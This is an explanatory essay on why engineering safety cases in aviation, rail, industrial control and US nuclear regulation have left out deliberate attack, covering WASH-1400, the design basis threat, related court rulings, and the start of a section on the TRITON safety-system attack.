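# Leaving deliberate attack out of safety cases

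## How safety arguments came to leave out attackers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In several industries, an operator must produce one before running a reactor, an offshore platform or a railway signalling system, and must keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. For most of the method's history, the engineers who wrote these arguments considered causes of harm such as broken equipment, human error and natural events, but left deliberate attacks to specialists in security, which was a separate discipline.

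The definition follows the one in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, which comes from the ministry's standard for defence equipment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems. Much of the pressure for it came from disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. All of these were accidents, which probably helps explain why the method developed around faults and mistakes.

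### A small safety case

Suppose a factory runs a steam boiler with an electronic shutdown system. A sensor reads the pressure, a small computer compares the reading with a limit, and a valve cuts off the fuel when the pressure exceeds that limit. A much-shortened safety case might read as follows.

- Top claim: the boiler is acceptably safe to run at this site.
- Supporting claim on response: the shutdown system cuts off the fuel in time whenever the pressure passes 10 bar. Evidence: records of tests on the installed system.
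- Supporting claim on reliability: the shutdown system fails to act at most once in every thousand times the boiler needs it. Evidence: failure records for the sensor, computer and valve, and a calculation that combines them.
- Assumption: no unauthorised access to the shutdown system.

*Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) defines the usual terms. Claims are assertions about the system, arguments link the evidence to the claims, and assumptions are claims made without justification. "No unauthorised access" could have been a claim like the other two, because it is either true or false of this factory and somebody could collect evidence for it.

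If an intruder gains access to the computer and raises the limit from 10 bar to 30, the boiler may burst even though all the safety evidence is still accurate. The test records are correct because the system did pass when it was tested, and the failure rates are correct because no component has failed.

### Hazard, risk, safety and security

The basic terms come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide to drafting safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Harm is injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as excess pressure in the boiler. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary,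 defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". This includes the boiler's shutdown system but not the thickness of its steel wall.

These definitions do not exclude attackers. Excess pressure is a source of harm whether or not anyone intended it. The only difficulty is with the probability part of risk, because the probability of an attack is hard to estimate. ISO and IEC even tell drafters to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", though the people they list as examples are children, the elderly and people with disabilities, which suggests they had mishandling in mind more than sabotage. They also warn that "safe" means protected from *recognized* hazards, not from all hazards, so what counts as safe depends largely on which hazards the analysts look for.

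Security here means protecting a system against people who would misuse it, damage it or take control of it. Netkachova and Bloomfield draw the common distinction that safety protects the environment from the system, while security protects the system from the environment. A guard that keeps a worker's hand out of a press is a safety measure, and a lock on the press's control cabinet is a security measure. The distinction is useful, but some events involve both safety and security. The intruder at the boiler comes from the environment and causes harm to it.

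### Two professions

For a long time, safety and security engineers could work without each other. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues point out in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that safety systems were mostly closed, stand-alone products. Outsiders had no connection through which to reach them, so preventing unauthorised access meant putting up a fence and locking the door. Hänninen and colleagues also describe how the two disciplines came to have separate standards, separate teams within a company and separate authorities assessing the results.

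Safety engineers also learn different methods of analysis from security specialists. They use fault trees and failure mode analysis to trace how a malfunction leads to an accident, while security specialists use threat models and attack trees, which start from an attacker with a goal. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, cites work by Johnson and Kelly on how the two communities differ in processes, information, language and professional philosophy.

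Safety and security practice also differ over publication. After an accident, investigators tend to publish what went wrong in detail, so that other operators can look for the same fault. Security staff who find a weakness have good reason to keep it quiet until someone has repaired it, because an attacker, unlike a corroded pipe, could make use of a published report. For the same reason, the guards at a sensitive site do not disclose what sort of attacker would get past them. This can leave a safety engineer unable to check the security work on which the safety case depends.

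Independent researchers announce weaknesses in public, and a safety team may not have an answer ready. At a security conference in April 2013, Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to show an Android phone taking control of an airliner. Netkachova and Bloomfield maintain that the attack would not work on certified flight systems because the simulated conditions were unrealistic, but they do not work through the technical detail. Their advice on method does not depend on whether they are right about this attack. A manufacturer that has already argued about attackers in its safety case is better placed to rebut or concede such a claim.

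Safety systems have meanwhile become less isolated. Manufacturers have added connections for remote diagnostics and other services, and Netkachova and Bloomfield say that the "air gap", the physical separation between a safety system and outside networks, is often a myth.

### Exclusion by definition, by scope and by assumption

Standards and safety cases leave out attack in three ways. They can define the causes of harm to include only faults, errors and natural events. They can explicitly exclude attack, or security in general, from their scope. Or they can assume that somebody else has secured the system.

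In aviation, the definitions used in safety analysis clearly exclude deliberate attack. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance for manufacturers, who must show that the worse the effect of a system failure on an airliner, the rarer that failure is. The analysis covers "failure conditions", which arise from failures or errors, with allowance for external events. An error is a mistake by the crew, a mechanic or a designer. External events include gusts, lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but "the term does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts", so an analyst who follows these definitions has no obvious place to include such acts.

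The FAA acknowledged the gap in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule published nine days before the guidance. The proposal describes the agency's existing regulations, including the one the guidance explains, as inadequate for the weaknesses that greater connectivity brings. Since 2009 the FAA has addressed these weaknesses through special conditions, which are rules for one aircraft design at a time. They require the manufacturer to isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, prevent malicious changes to them, and set up procedures that keep the protection in place. The European regulator added equivalent provisions to its general standards in July 2020. The FAA was still working case by case in June 2026, when it issued special conditions for a modified Boeing 757 and had yet to submit a final rule for White House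 approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026).

The proposed rule has its own exclusion, since it covers only electronic intrusion and leaves physical sabotage, such as cut wires and contaminated fuel, to other federal agencies. An argument about hacking therefore accompanies the failure analysis, but the certification engineer has to trust that another agency has one about sabotage.

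Definitions can also exclude attackers without mentioning them. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines a mishap as an event resulting in "unintentional" death, injury or damage, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned" event. According to a briefing hosted by NDIA, the US defence industry association, the standard uses "unplanned" because mishaps are typically not planned. A military standard needs to separate accidents from the harm weapons are meant to do, so the drafters may not have been thinking of saboteurs, but the wording, read literally, excludes them.

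A scope clause leaves out security more openly. The European railway standard EN 50126-1, in the version adopted by SIST (2018), the Slovenian standards body, "does not specify requirements for ensuring system security". The standard has a chapter on the safety case, as the contents list of *EN 50126-1:2017* (2017) shows, so an engineer can follow it to a finished safety case without meeting a security requirement. CENELEC, the organisation behind EN 50126-1, has also published a companion, *CLC/TS 50701:2023* (2023), which gives railway operators and suppliers guidance on managing cybersecurity within the life cycle that EN 50126-1 lays down. An engineer who reads only EN 50126-1 will miss that guidance.

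OPC UA Safety is a real case of exclusion by assumption, the form in the boiler example. It specifies how industrial controllers exchange messages that safety depends on, such as an order to stop a machine. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *OPC UA Safety Specification* presents it as suitable for uses up to SIL 4, the most demanding of the four safety integrity levels, and IEC (2025) has published it as an international standard. Its designers took what engineers call a black channel approach. They built checks for lost, late or garbled messages into a safety layer on top of the network, so that they did not have to rely on the network to deliver messages intact.

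The specification's designers treated attacks differently from faults. In the security clause, the OPC Foundation, the industry body behind the specification, states that an adequate reduction of the risk from malevolent attacks "is necessary for a meaningful application of this document", but the document contains no measures for achieving it. Whoever builds the final installation must carry out a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443, a separate family of industrial security standards. Compliance tests also leave out security, because the Foundation assumes that the underlying mechanisms provide enough of it. The designers therefore don't rely on the network to prevent faults, but they do rely on it to keep out attackers. An ordinary checksum catches a message that electrical noise has garbled, but an attacker who can write a false message can also compute a matching checksum.

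This exclusion is relatively candid because it names the dependency and identifies the people who must deal with it. But it doesn't quantify "adequate", and a product can pass every compliance test before anyone has done the security analysis needed to make the result meaningful.

### A dispute over the assumption

The IEC has offered much the same assumption as general advice in TR 63069 (IEC, 2019), a technical report on using IEC 62443 together with IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. One of the report's guiding principles is that evaluations of safety functions "should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin accepted recommending effective countermeasures but objected to assuming them while evaluating safety. David Mentré answered with the example of a railway interlocking, the device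 that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. An attacker who can overwrite its software can make it do anything, including cause a collision. Mentré asked how anyone could show such a device to be safe without assuming that something keeps the attacker out.

Hunter (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, sided with Mentré but granted that the principle could have been better worded. He argued that, under the usual rule for fault trees, an analyst who cannot establish how likely a component is to fail must treat its failure as certain. If the same rule applies to security measures, the safety evaluation cannot rely on them. Hunter also accepted that nobody can assure the effectiveness of cybersecurity with as much certainty as the safety function it protects.

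That concession explains why engineers need the assumption, but it also weakens the principle, because a carefully calculated failure rate may rest on something much less certain. Some months earlier, Squair (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, had suggested, in a question, that a security function should need the same level of assurance as the safety function it protects. On Hunter's account, a security function cannot reach that level.

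### When an exclusion is sound

A safety case can soundly leave out attack if another argument covers it and the two arguments fit together. No single document can argue everything, so engineers routinely make one argument conditional on another. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance on drawing safety arguments as diagrams, allows the writer to argue that one system operates safely if a second system is in a stated condition, and to record that condition as an assumption.

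Coverage is easier to check than fit, because somebody either has or has not argued that intruders cannot reach the boiler's controls. Fit is harder because the factory's security team may have protected the office network and assumed that the boiler was the engineers' concern, or may have considered only outsiders when the safety case also needs protection from a contractor with a laptop. Security measures can also do damage. Hunter mentions patches that block an interlocking's safety function and expired certificates that shut staff out in an emergency. In *IEC TR 63069*, Ladkin (2019) was asked whether TR 63069 was written on the assumption that such conflicts don't occur. He replied that the report's writers had ignored the point and would have to confront it.

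Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, identifies three ways in which an intruder can upset a finished safety analysis: by creating a hazard, by making a known hazard more frequent, or by disabling the function that guards against it. His example of the second is a programmable device that cuts the power when current leaks from a building's wiring. Suppose the analysts accept the risk because they expect the device to malfunction only once a year. An intruder who gets in through the smart meter can make the device malfunction, wait for someone to reset it, and repeat this every day. The analysts considered this hazard, but their estimate of its frequency is now too low by a factor of 365, and no review of ordinary component failures would reveal the error.

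When there is no second argument, or the two arguments are not connected, readers of a safety case tend to assume that whatever it does not consider does not happen. Hänninen and colleagues found such omissions when they studied vehicles being developed for an underground mine, some of which an operator above ground could drive remotely through wired and wireless networks. They carried out a preliminary hazard analysis under the machinery safety standard IEC 62061, then widened the system description to include people who might misuse the system, deliberately or by accident. They found new hazards "quite easily". The first analysis had missed these hazards because their root causes did not count as failures. Hänninen and colleagues do not report how many they found, so the study cannot show how common such omissions are. But a certifier who read only the first analysis would have seen little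 to suggest that any hazards were missing.

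## Nuclear power: sabotage left out of the risk calculation

Nuclear regulators in the United States have left deliberate attack out of both the list of dangers that a reactor's owner must design against and the calculation of how often a reactor core will melt. They explained both decisions in public documents, and critics have disputed their reasons in hearings, courts and journals ever since.

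### Enemies of the United States

Section 50.13 of the US federal regulations on reactor licensing, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, contains the design exclusion: an applicant for a licence need not provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the country. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the regulations, took over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975.

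The AEC adopted the rule in September 1967, during a dispute with Paul Siegel, a Miami resident. Florida Power & Light wanted to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of the city, and Siegel feared a bombing attack from Cuba. *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit ruling that ended the dispute, recounts the history. The licensing board let Siegel take part but asked the AEC whether it should consider enemy attack. Six days later the AEC told the board not to and enclosed a copy of the rule, which it had just proposed. When Siegel tried to raise the subject in cross-examination, the board upheld objections to his questions.

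Siegel had also argued that the probability of an attack in 1967 mattered less than the probability between 1970 and 2011, when the company expected the reactors to run. Neither the AEC nor the court estimated the latter.

The AEC defended its position by arguing that a civilian company could not predict an enemy's weapons or design against them. It also said that defending the country was the military's job and that all citizens shared the burden. Much of the relevant information was classified, and the AEC did not want to discuss the rest in public hearings. It added that a reactor's massive containment building and rapid shutdown systems might help in an attack, although that was not their purpose.

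The AEC's argument was about who should deal with an attack, and it didn't imply that one was improbable. The argument was fairly strong, since an electricity company can't shoot down bombers. The D.C. Circuit accepted it, reasoning that Congress expected an applicant to prove the plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might have in 1984. The judges held only that the AEC could exclude enemy attack, and did not have to decide whether the reactors would be safe in one.

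The rule defines an enemy as a foreign government "or other person", which leaves unclear who counts as one. A foreign air force clearly does and a disgruntled employee probably doesn't, but a small armed group might or might not. The NRC has separate security rules for attackers whom a plant's own guards might be expected to fight. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* extends the exemption to newer kinds of licence, covering companies that seek approval for a standard reactor design or for a site on which to build one.

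### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

A few years later, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number, calculated how often a core will melt. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took 60 people and various consultants three years and cost about four million dollars. It was the first large probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of American reactors. A PRA uses the frequencies of initiating events and the failure rates of barriers to calculate how often accidents will occur.

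Commercial reactors of the types Rasmussen's team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record was far too short to measure the frequency of an event that might happen only once in thousands of years, so the team had to calculate it.

The analysts started from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe in the cooling system, and drew an event tree. This is a diagram that branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works or fails. To find the probability of failure at a branch, they used a fault tree to combine data on failures of pumps and valves and on mistakes by staff. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, and that the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. The frequency of a core melt by this route is

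1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per reactor-year.

The team screened thousands of such routes at two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Their combined estimate was about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Among the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, the chance of a core melt would be about one in 200 each year.

A total of this kind covers only the initiating events on the analysts' list. The study's summary addresses how the team knew that it had included all accidents. The answer mentions earthquakes, floods and tornadoes but not sabotage, and concludes that the team is unlikely to have overlooked anything that would significantly change the risk. A reader of the summary alone could easily have taken the figure of one in 20,000 to cover every cause.

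The team was more candid in the main report, writing in a section on the study's limitations that many people had asked it to examine sabotage, but "no convincing way could be found to estimate the probability" of sabotage against any target. It nevertheless believed that saboteurs would find it hard to cause an accident that harmed many members of the public.

In November 1972, a few months after the study began, three hijackers made an airline pilot circle the nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash into them. According to Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*, the AEC maintained that a crash might have released only a little radiation, but the plant still suspended operations.

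### The reply to the critics

Eight of the roughly 90 organisations and individuals who commented on the team's 1974 draft asked about sabotage, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, the energy analyst Amory Lovins and a study group from the American Physical Society. The team replied in the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the final study. It repeated that nobody had a comprehensive method for estimating the probability of sabotage. It added that nuclear plants appeared far less susceptible than most other industrial targets, that the probability of successful sabotage appeared low, and that the worst consequences would be no more severe than those of the worst accident in the study.

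People can consistently call something improbable without having a number for it, as most would with the burglary of a bank vault. But such a judgement cannot be added to one in 20,000, and the team's description of the risk as "low" doesn't show whether sabotage would add a hundredth to the total or double it.

Even with the limit on consequences, sabotage could raise the risk, because risk also depends on probability. The worst accident in the study would kill 3,300 people within a short time, and the team estimated its probability at about one in a billion per reactor-year. If saboteurs could cause the same release once in a million reactor-years, the maximum number of deaths would stay the same, but the expected number of deaths from such releases would be a thousand times higher.

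An attacker can also choose the circumstances. The team combined each possible release of radioactivity with different weather conditions and population densities. It found that the worst combinations could multiply the consequences by 100 to 1,000, but were less likely by roughly the same factor. That offset is reasonable for accidents, which happen in any weather, but a saboteur could wait until the wind was blowing towards a city.

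Redundant equipment raises a similar difficulty. If each of two pumps fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both will fail together only one time in 10,000. The team knew that failures are often not independent, and put considerable effort into studying "common mode failures", in which one event disables several components. An intruder who knows where both pumps are could also cause a common mode failure, but no record of past breakdowns includes one of this kind.

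In 1979, the NRC announced the findings of a group that had reviewed the study. The reviewers concluded that the team had greatly understated the error bounds on its accident probabilities and had ignored or evaded some cogent comments from critics, and that the summary had lent itself to misuse in discussions of reactor risk. These criticisms concerned the accident figures, which were supposed to be the well-founded part of the study, and they also make the summary's omission of sabotage harder to excuse.

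### From a limitation to a standard

By 1984 PRA was common in the nuclear industry, but it still left out sabotage. That September, the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* (NUREG-1050) reviewed the state of the method. According to its short section on sabotage, analysts had never estimated the risk, "principally because of difficulties in quantifying the threat frequency", and others were dealing with the threat outside PRA.

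Analysts had included other hazards whose frequency was hard to estimate. The NRC's reviewers listed ten external causes of accidents that analysts considered, including volcanoes, lightning and collisions by aircraft, barges and ships. For core melts caused by earthquakes, they thought it reasonable to give a frequency range whose top was 100 to 1,000 times its bottom. Rasmussen's team had raised its estimate of the frequency of damaging earthquakes 20 to 50 times between the draft and the final version, and still kept earthquakes in the calculation.

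So uncertainty alone does not explain the exclusion. A better explanation, though the NRC's reviewers did not offer it, is that attackers can adapt to what engineers do. If engineers strengthen a wall, attackers may look for a weaker one, whereas the next earthquake is exactly as likely as before. Geologists can also learn something about future earthquakes from past ones, but a new group of attackers may have little in common with the last.

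The reviewers also thought that earthquake analysis had been worthwhile despite the uncertainty, because it exposed weak points in plants. The same is true of sabotage analysis, and security analysts had already borrowed the method for it. In a vital area analysis, they use a fault tree to find which combinations of rooms an intruder would have to reach to melt the core. Suppose the core melts if an intruder destroys either the control room or both of two pumps. Guards can then prevent the melt by protecting the control room and one of the pumps. Analysts can work out where guards are needed without estimating how often intruders will come.

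The American Nuclear Society and ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, publish the industry's current standard for probabilistic risk assessments of operating plants. The *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) covers internal failures, floods, fires, earthquakes and high winds, and has a further part for "other hazards". It explicitly excludes only deliberate security threats, such as sabotage and terrorism. An analyst following it can therefore count an airliner crashing into a reactor after engine failure, but not one flown into it by a hijacker, even if the damage is identical.

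A reader of the standard meets this exclusion by scope in the opening paragraphs, whereas the 1975 summary gave its readers no such notice.

### The design basis threat

The NRC uses a design basis threat instead of an attack frequency. This specifies the numbers, skills and equipment of the attackers that a protected site must be able to defeat. The public version, in section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations, describes trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, who carry automatic weapons and explosives, and who may strike in several groups or have help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks. The NRC keeps the more exact description secret, including the number of attackers.

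Guards then have to show that they can defeat attackers. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to evaluate security at each plant at least once every three years, partly through a mock attack. A team plays the attackers, using laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to melt the core.

Security engineers have a formula that relates such exercises to risk. Mary Lynn Garcia, then at Sandia National Laboratories, gives it in her textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001):

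risk = P(A) × (1 − P(E)) × C

Here P(A) is the probability of an attack during some period, P(E) is the probability that the site's protection defeats the attack, and C is the consequence if it doesn't. Since P(A) is usually unknown, analysts often set it to 1 and calculate what they call conditional risk. If P(E) is 0.9, for example, an attack has a 10% chance of success. That figure is useful for deciding where to put a fence. But it is a probability per attack, so nobody can add it to the one in 20,000, which is a probability per year, without knowing P(A).

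Setting the design basis threat also involves some judgement about frequency. If the NRC tells plants to prepare for a certain number of attackers rather than twice as many, somebody has judged the larger group too unlikely, too expensive to resist or somebody else's responsibility. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NRC staff had removed some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. The auditors thought this made it look as if what the industry considered feasible to defend against, and not only what terrorists might do, had guided the NRC.

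In February 1993, a man drove a station wagon through a gate at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and into the turbine building. Staff took about four hours to find him, and he had no bomb. Later that month, terrorists detonated a van bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. These events led the NRC to add vehicle bombs in 1994 to the threats that plants must withstand.

Aircraft are outside the design basis threat. For new reactors, the NRC covers them in a 2009 rule, section 50.150 of its regulations, which requires designers to assess the effects of a large commercial airliner hitting the plant. They must show that the core would stay cooled or the containment intact, and that the spent fuel would stay cooled or its pool intact. Designers assume the crash happens and do not estimate how often hijackers will attempt one. The rule partly brings attack back into reactor design, more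 than forty years after the AEC said it did not belong there. It did not apply to reactors already running, though the NRC had ordered their owners to plan for large fires and explosions.

### Terrorism in the courts

After 2001, opponents of nuclear projects turned to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 instead of the Atomic Energy Act, on which Siegel had relied. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve. The opponents argued that if an attack on a nuclear site would contaminate the surrounding land, the NRC should study that too.

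*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) concerned a store for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC had refused to consider terrorism in its environmental review. It argued that an attack was too remote from its decision to license the store, that nobody could determine the risk, that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public review was unsuitable for sensitive information. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that none of these arguments justified an outright refusal. It said the NRC could examine the likely forms of attack, the weak points of the site and the releases that might follow without a numerical probability. The court also found the NRC inconsistent for calling terrorism speculative while spending heavily on defences against it.

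The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, came to the opposite conclusion in 2009. The state's environmental department wanted the NRC to consider an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC*, the court held that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision. Here, harm would occur only if terrorists attacked and the agencies responsible for air security failed to stop them. The judges added that the NRC had already considered sabotage in a general study of licence renewal and had concluded that the consequences would be no worse than those of a severe accident. Rasmussen's team had used much the same argument in 1975, and it has the same weakness here.

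The two courts were partly answering different questions. The Third Circuit asked who is legally responsible for an effect, and the law commonly treats a criminal's free choice as breaking the chain of causes. The Ninth Circuit was more concerned with whether the NRC could say anything useful about attacks. It seems to have been right that the NRC could, since vital area analyses and mock attacks already provided useful information. The Third Circuit's reasoning is not much help to an engineer, because a reactor with a weak wall is more dangerous than one with a strong wall, whoever would be legally responsible for a breach.

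The NRC responded by considering terrorism in environmental reviews only for sites within the Ninth Circuit. The 2006 ruling may carry less weight now. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of NEPA reviews.

In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), opponents also challenged the design basis threat directly, arguing that the NRC should have included attacks from the air when it revised the threat in 2007. The Ninth Circuit upheld the NRC's decision to leave active defence against aircraft to the military and other federal agencies, while plants limited the damage from any crash. The same court had told the NRC to consider terrorism three years earlier, but here it accepted a division of responsibility very similar to the AEC's in 1967.

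The Diablo Canyon case then returned to court. Mothers for Peace had won the right to have the NRC consider an attack, and NRC staff had written a supplementary review of terrorism, which found that it would have no significant effect on the environment. Much of the evidence was secret, so the group asked for a closed hearing in which its representatives could see and contest it. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the NRC did not have to hold one.

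Secrecy was one of the AEC's original reasons for separating the security analysis from the accident analysis, and probably the one that has lasted best. Outsiders can examine the accident analysis in detail, as the reviewers of WASH-1400 did, but secrecy means they have to take the security analysis largely on trust. Even with secrecy, cleared NRC staff could combine the two analyses internally and publish only part of the result.

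### Can anyone estimate how often attackers will come?

Some analysts have tried to supply the missing frequency of attacks. After 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security built a risk assessment for bioterrorism on an event tree like those in WASH-1400. Its branches included terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use and which target to attack, and experts supplied a probability for each.

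Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended using probabilistic risk analysis for terrorism alongside other methods. The main argument for it is that governments must divide limited money among many threats, and can't do so sensibly without judging which are more likely. A planner who refuses to write down a probability still acts on one, for example when choosing a design basis threat.

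In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a committee of the National Research Council (2008) criticised the department's assessment for treating an intelligent adversary's decisions like random equipment failures. The committee wanted analysts to model what attackers are trying to achieve and derive their choices from that, so that the choices would change when the defences did.

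Brown and Cox (2011) went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argued that even unbiased and well-calibrated experts can give bad guidance, because attackers act on information they gather themselves. Suppose experts estimate that intruders at a plant will choose the north gate 80% of the time, and the managers move most of the guards there. An attacker who has watched the site will now choose the south gate. The estimate may have been accurate at first, but it became wrong because the managers acted on it.

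This objection is strong against estimates of where and how attackers will strike, which designers want most. It is weaker against a rough estimate of how often anyone will attack a reactor at all. Defences affect that frequency too, since they may deter attackers or send them to easier targets, but changes at one gate are unlikely to alter it much.

Even the rough estimate is hard to obtain from history. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years without an attack that melted a core. When an event has not happened in a given number of trials, statisticians often divide three by that number to get a 95% confidence upper limit on its rate. Here the limit is 3/5,000, or about one in 1,700 reactor-years, which is twelve times the frequency that WASH-1400 gave for all accidents together. The record is therefore compatible with sabotage being either a negligible risk or the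 largest risk at the plant. The calculation also assumes that the threat has been steady over half a century, which is doubtful.

Without estimating how often attacks will happen, an analyst can work out how often they would have to happen for a security measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a barrier costs $1 million a year and reduces an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 5%, and a successful attack would cost $100 billion. The barrier prevents an average loss of $5 billion per attack, so it pays for itself if attacks on that plant happen more than once in 5,000 years. Officials may find it easier to say whether they believe that than to estimate a frequency from scratch. Brown and Cox's objection still applies, because attackers may respond to the barrier by choosing a different plant.

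### Joining the two analyses

Recent technical work has mostly tried to connect security to PRA without estimating the frequency of attack. Christian, Prescott and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory described one method in *Integration of FLEX Equipment and Operator Actions in Plant Force-On-Force Models With Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2020). A computer simulation of an armed attack determines which equipment the attackers destroy and when. A second model, which follows the plant's condition over time as a PRA does, then calculates whether the operators can still cool the core, for instance with the portable pumps and generators that American plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

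The connection can change the result of a security analysis. In a conventional mock attack, the defenders lose once the attackers have destroyed a chosen set of equipment, but a real core takes time to overheat, and operators may be able to save it. Accounting for this makes the analysis more realistic. It may also let a plant's owner justify employing fewer guards, and one purpose of the research is to reduce the cost of security. The result is still the probability of a melt given an attack, so it cannot provide the term missing from WASH-1400, the probability of an attack.

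The NRC is rewriting its rules under Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump ordered a wholesale revision in May 2025. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) describes the order as intended to speed the deployment of nuclear technology. According to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026), the NRC dropped three planned rules in February 2026 that would have strengthened security for spent fuel and for an underground waste repository, and gave the change in priorities under the order as one of its reasons.

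A much larger change followed on 23 June, when the NRC (2026) proposed to replace old, prescriptive security requirements with a "performance-based framework designed to address credible risks". The formal notice, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026), presents the changes as a matter of efficiency and also revises drug and alcohol testing for staff. A performance-based rule sets the result a plant must achieve and gives the owner more freedom in how to achieve it, which could suit new reactor designs that differ greatly from old ones.

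The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had questioned the omission of sabotage from WASH-1400 half a century earlier, opposed the plan. The group said in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would let owners "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists and was meant simply to save them money. Part of the disagreement is over the word "credible". To decide which attacks are credible, the NRC has to judge how likely they are, and its own reviewers said in 1984 that the difficulty of doing this was the main reason for leaving sabotage out of PRA.

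The NRC is also revising its reactor safety rules, but in a separate document. By early July it had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation. Neither overhaul appears to have been final by late October. On October 28, gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported that the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order was a different, narrower rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects.

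## Process plants: the TRITON attack on a safety system

An accident at a refinery or chemical works, like one at a reactor, can kill people outside the site. Engineers in these industries therefore do a calculation much like a PRA, though usually smaller, to estimate how often a process will go dangerously wrong and how often the protective equipment will fail to stop it. In 2017, attackers used malicious software now known as TRITON to get into the protective equipment at a plant in Saudi Arabia.

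### What a safety instrumented system does

A plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system consists of separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state when the process goes wrong. It might stop a spinning machine or cut off the heat to a vessel of gas. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the security company Dragos, which calls TRITON "TRISIS", engineers usually connect the safety system so that the ordinary controls can't keep the process running once the safety system has acted. They also prefer designs that stop the process if the safety controller fails or loses power.

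Engineers rate these systems by safety integrity level (SIL). The levels come from the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of the general standard IEC 61508. The levels below are for a system that the plant needs no more than about once a year.

| Level | How often the system fails to act when needed |
|---|---|
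| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 time in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 time in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 time in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

For systems in more frequent or continuous use, the IEC sets limits on dangerous failures per hour instead.

Engineers choose a level by working backwards from the accident rate they will tolerate. Suppose the pressure in a vessel will rise dangerously once in ten years, and they will accept a burst vessel once in 10,000 years. The safety system may then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, which is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

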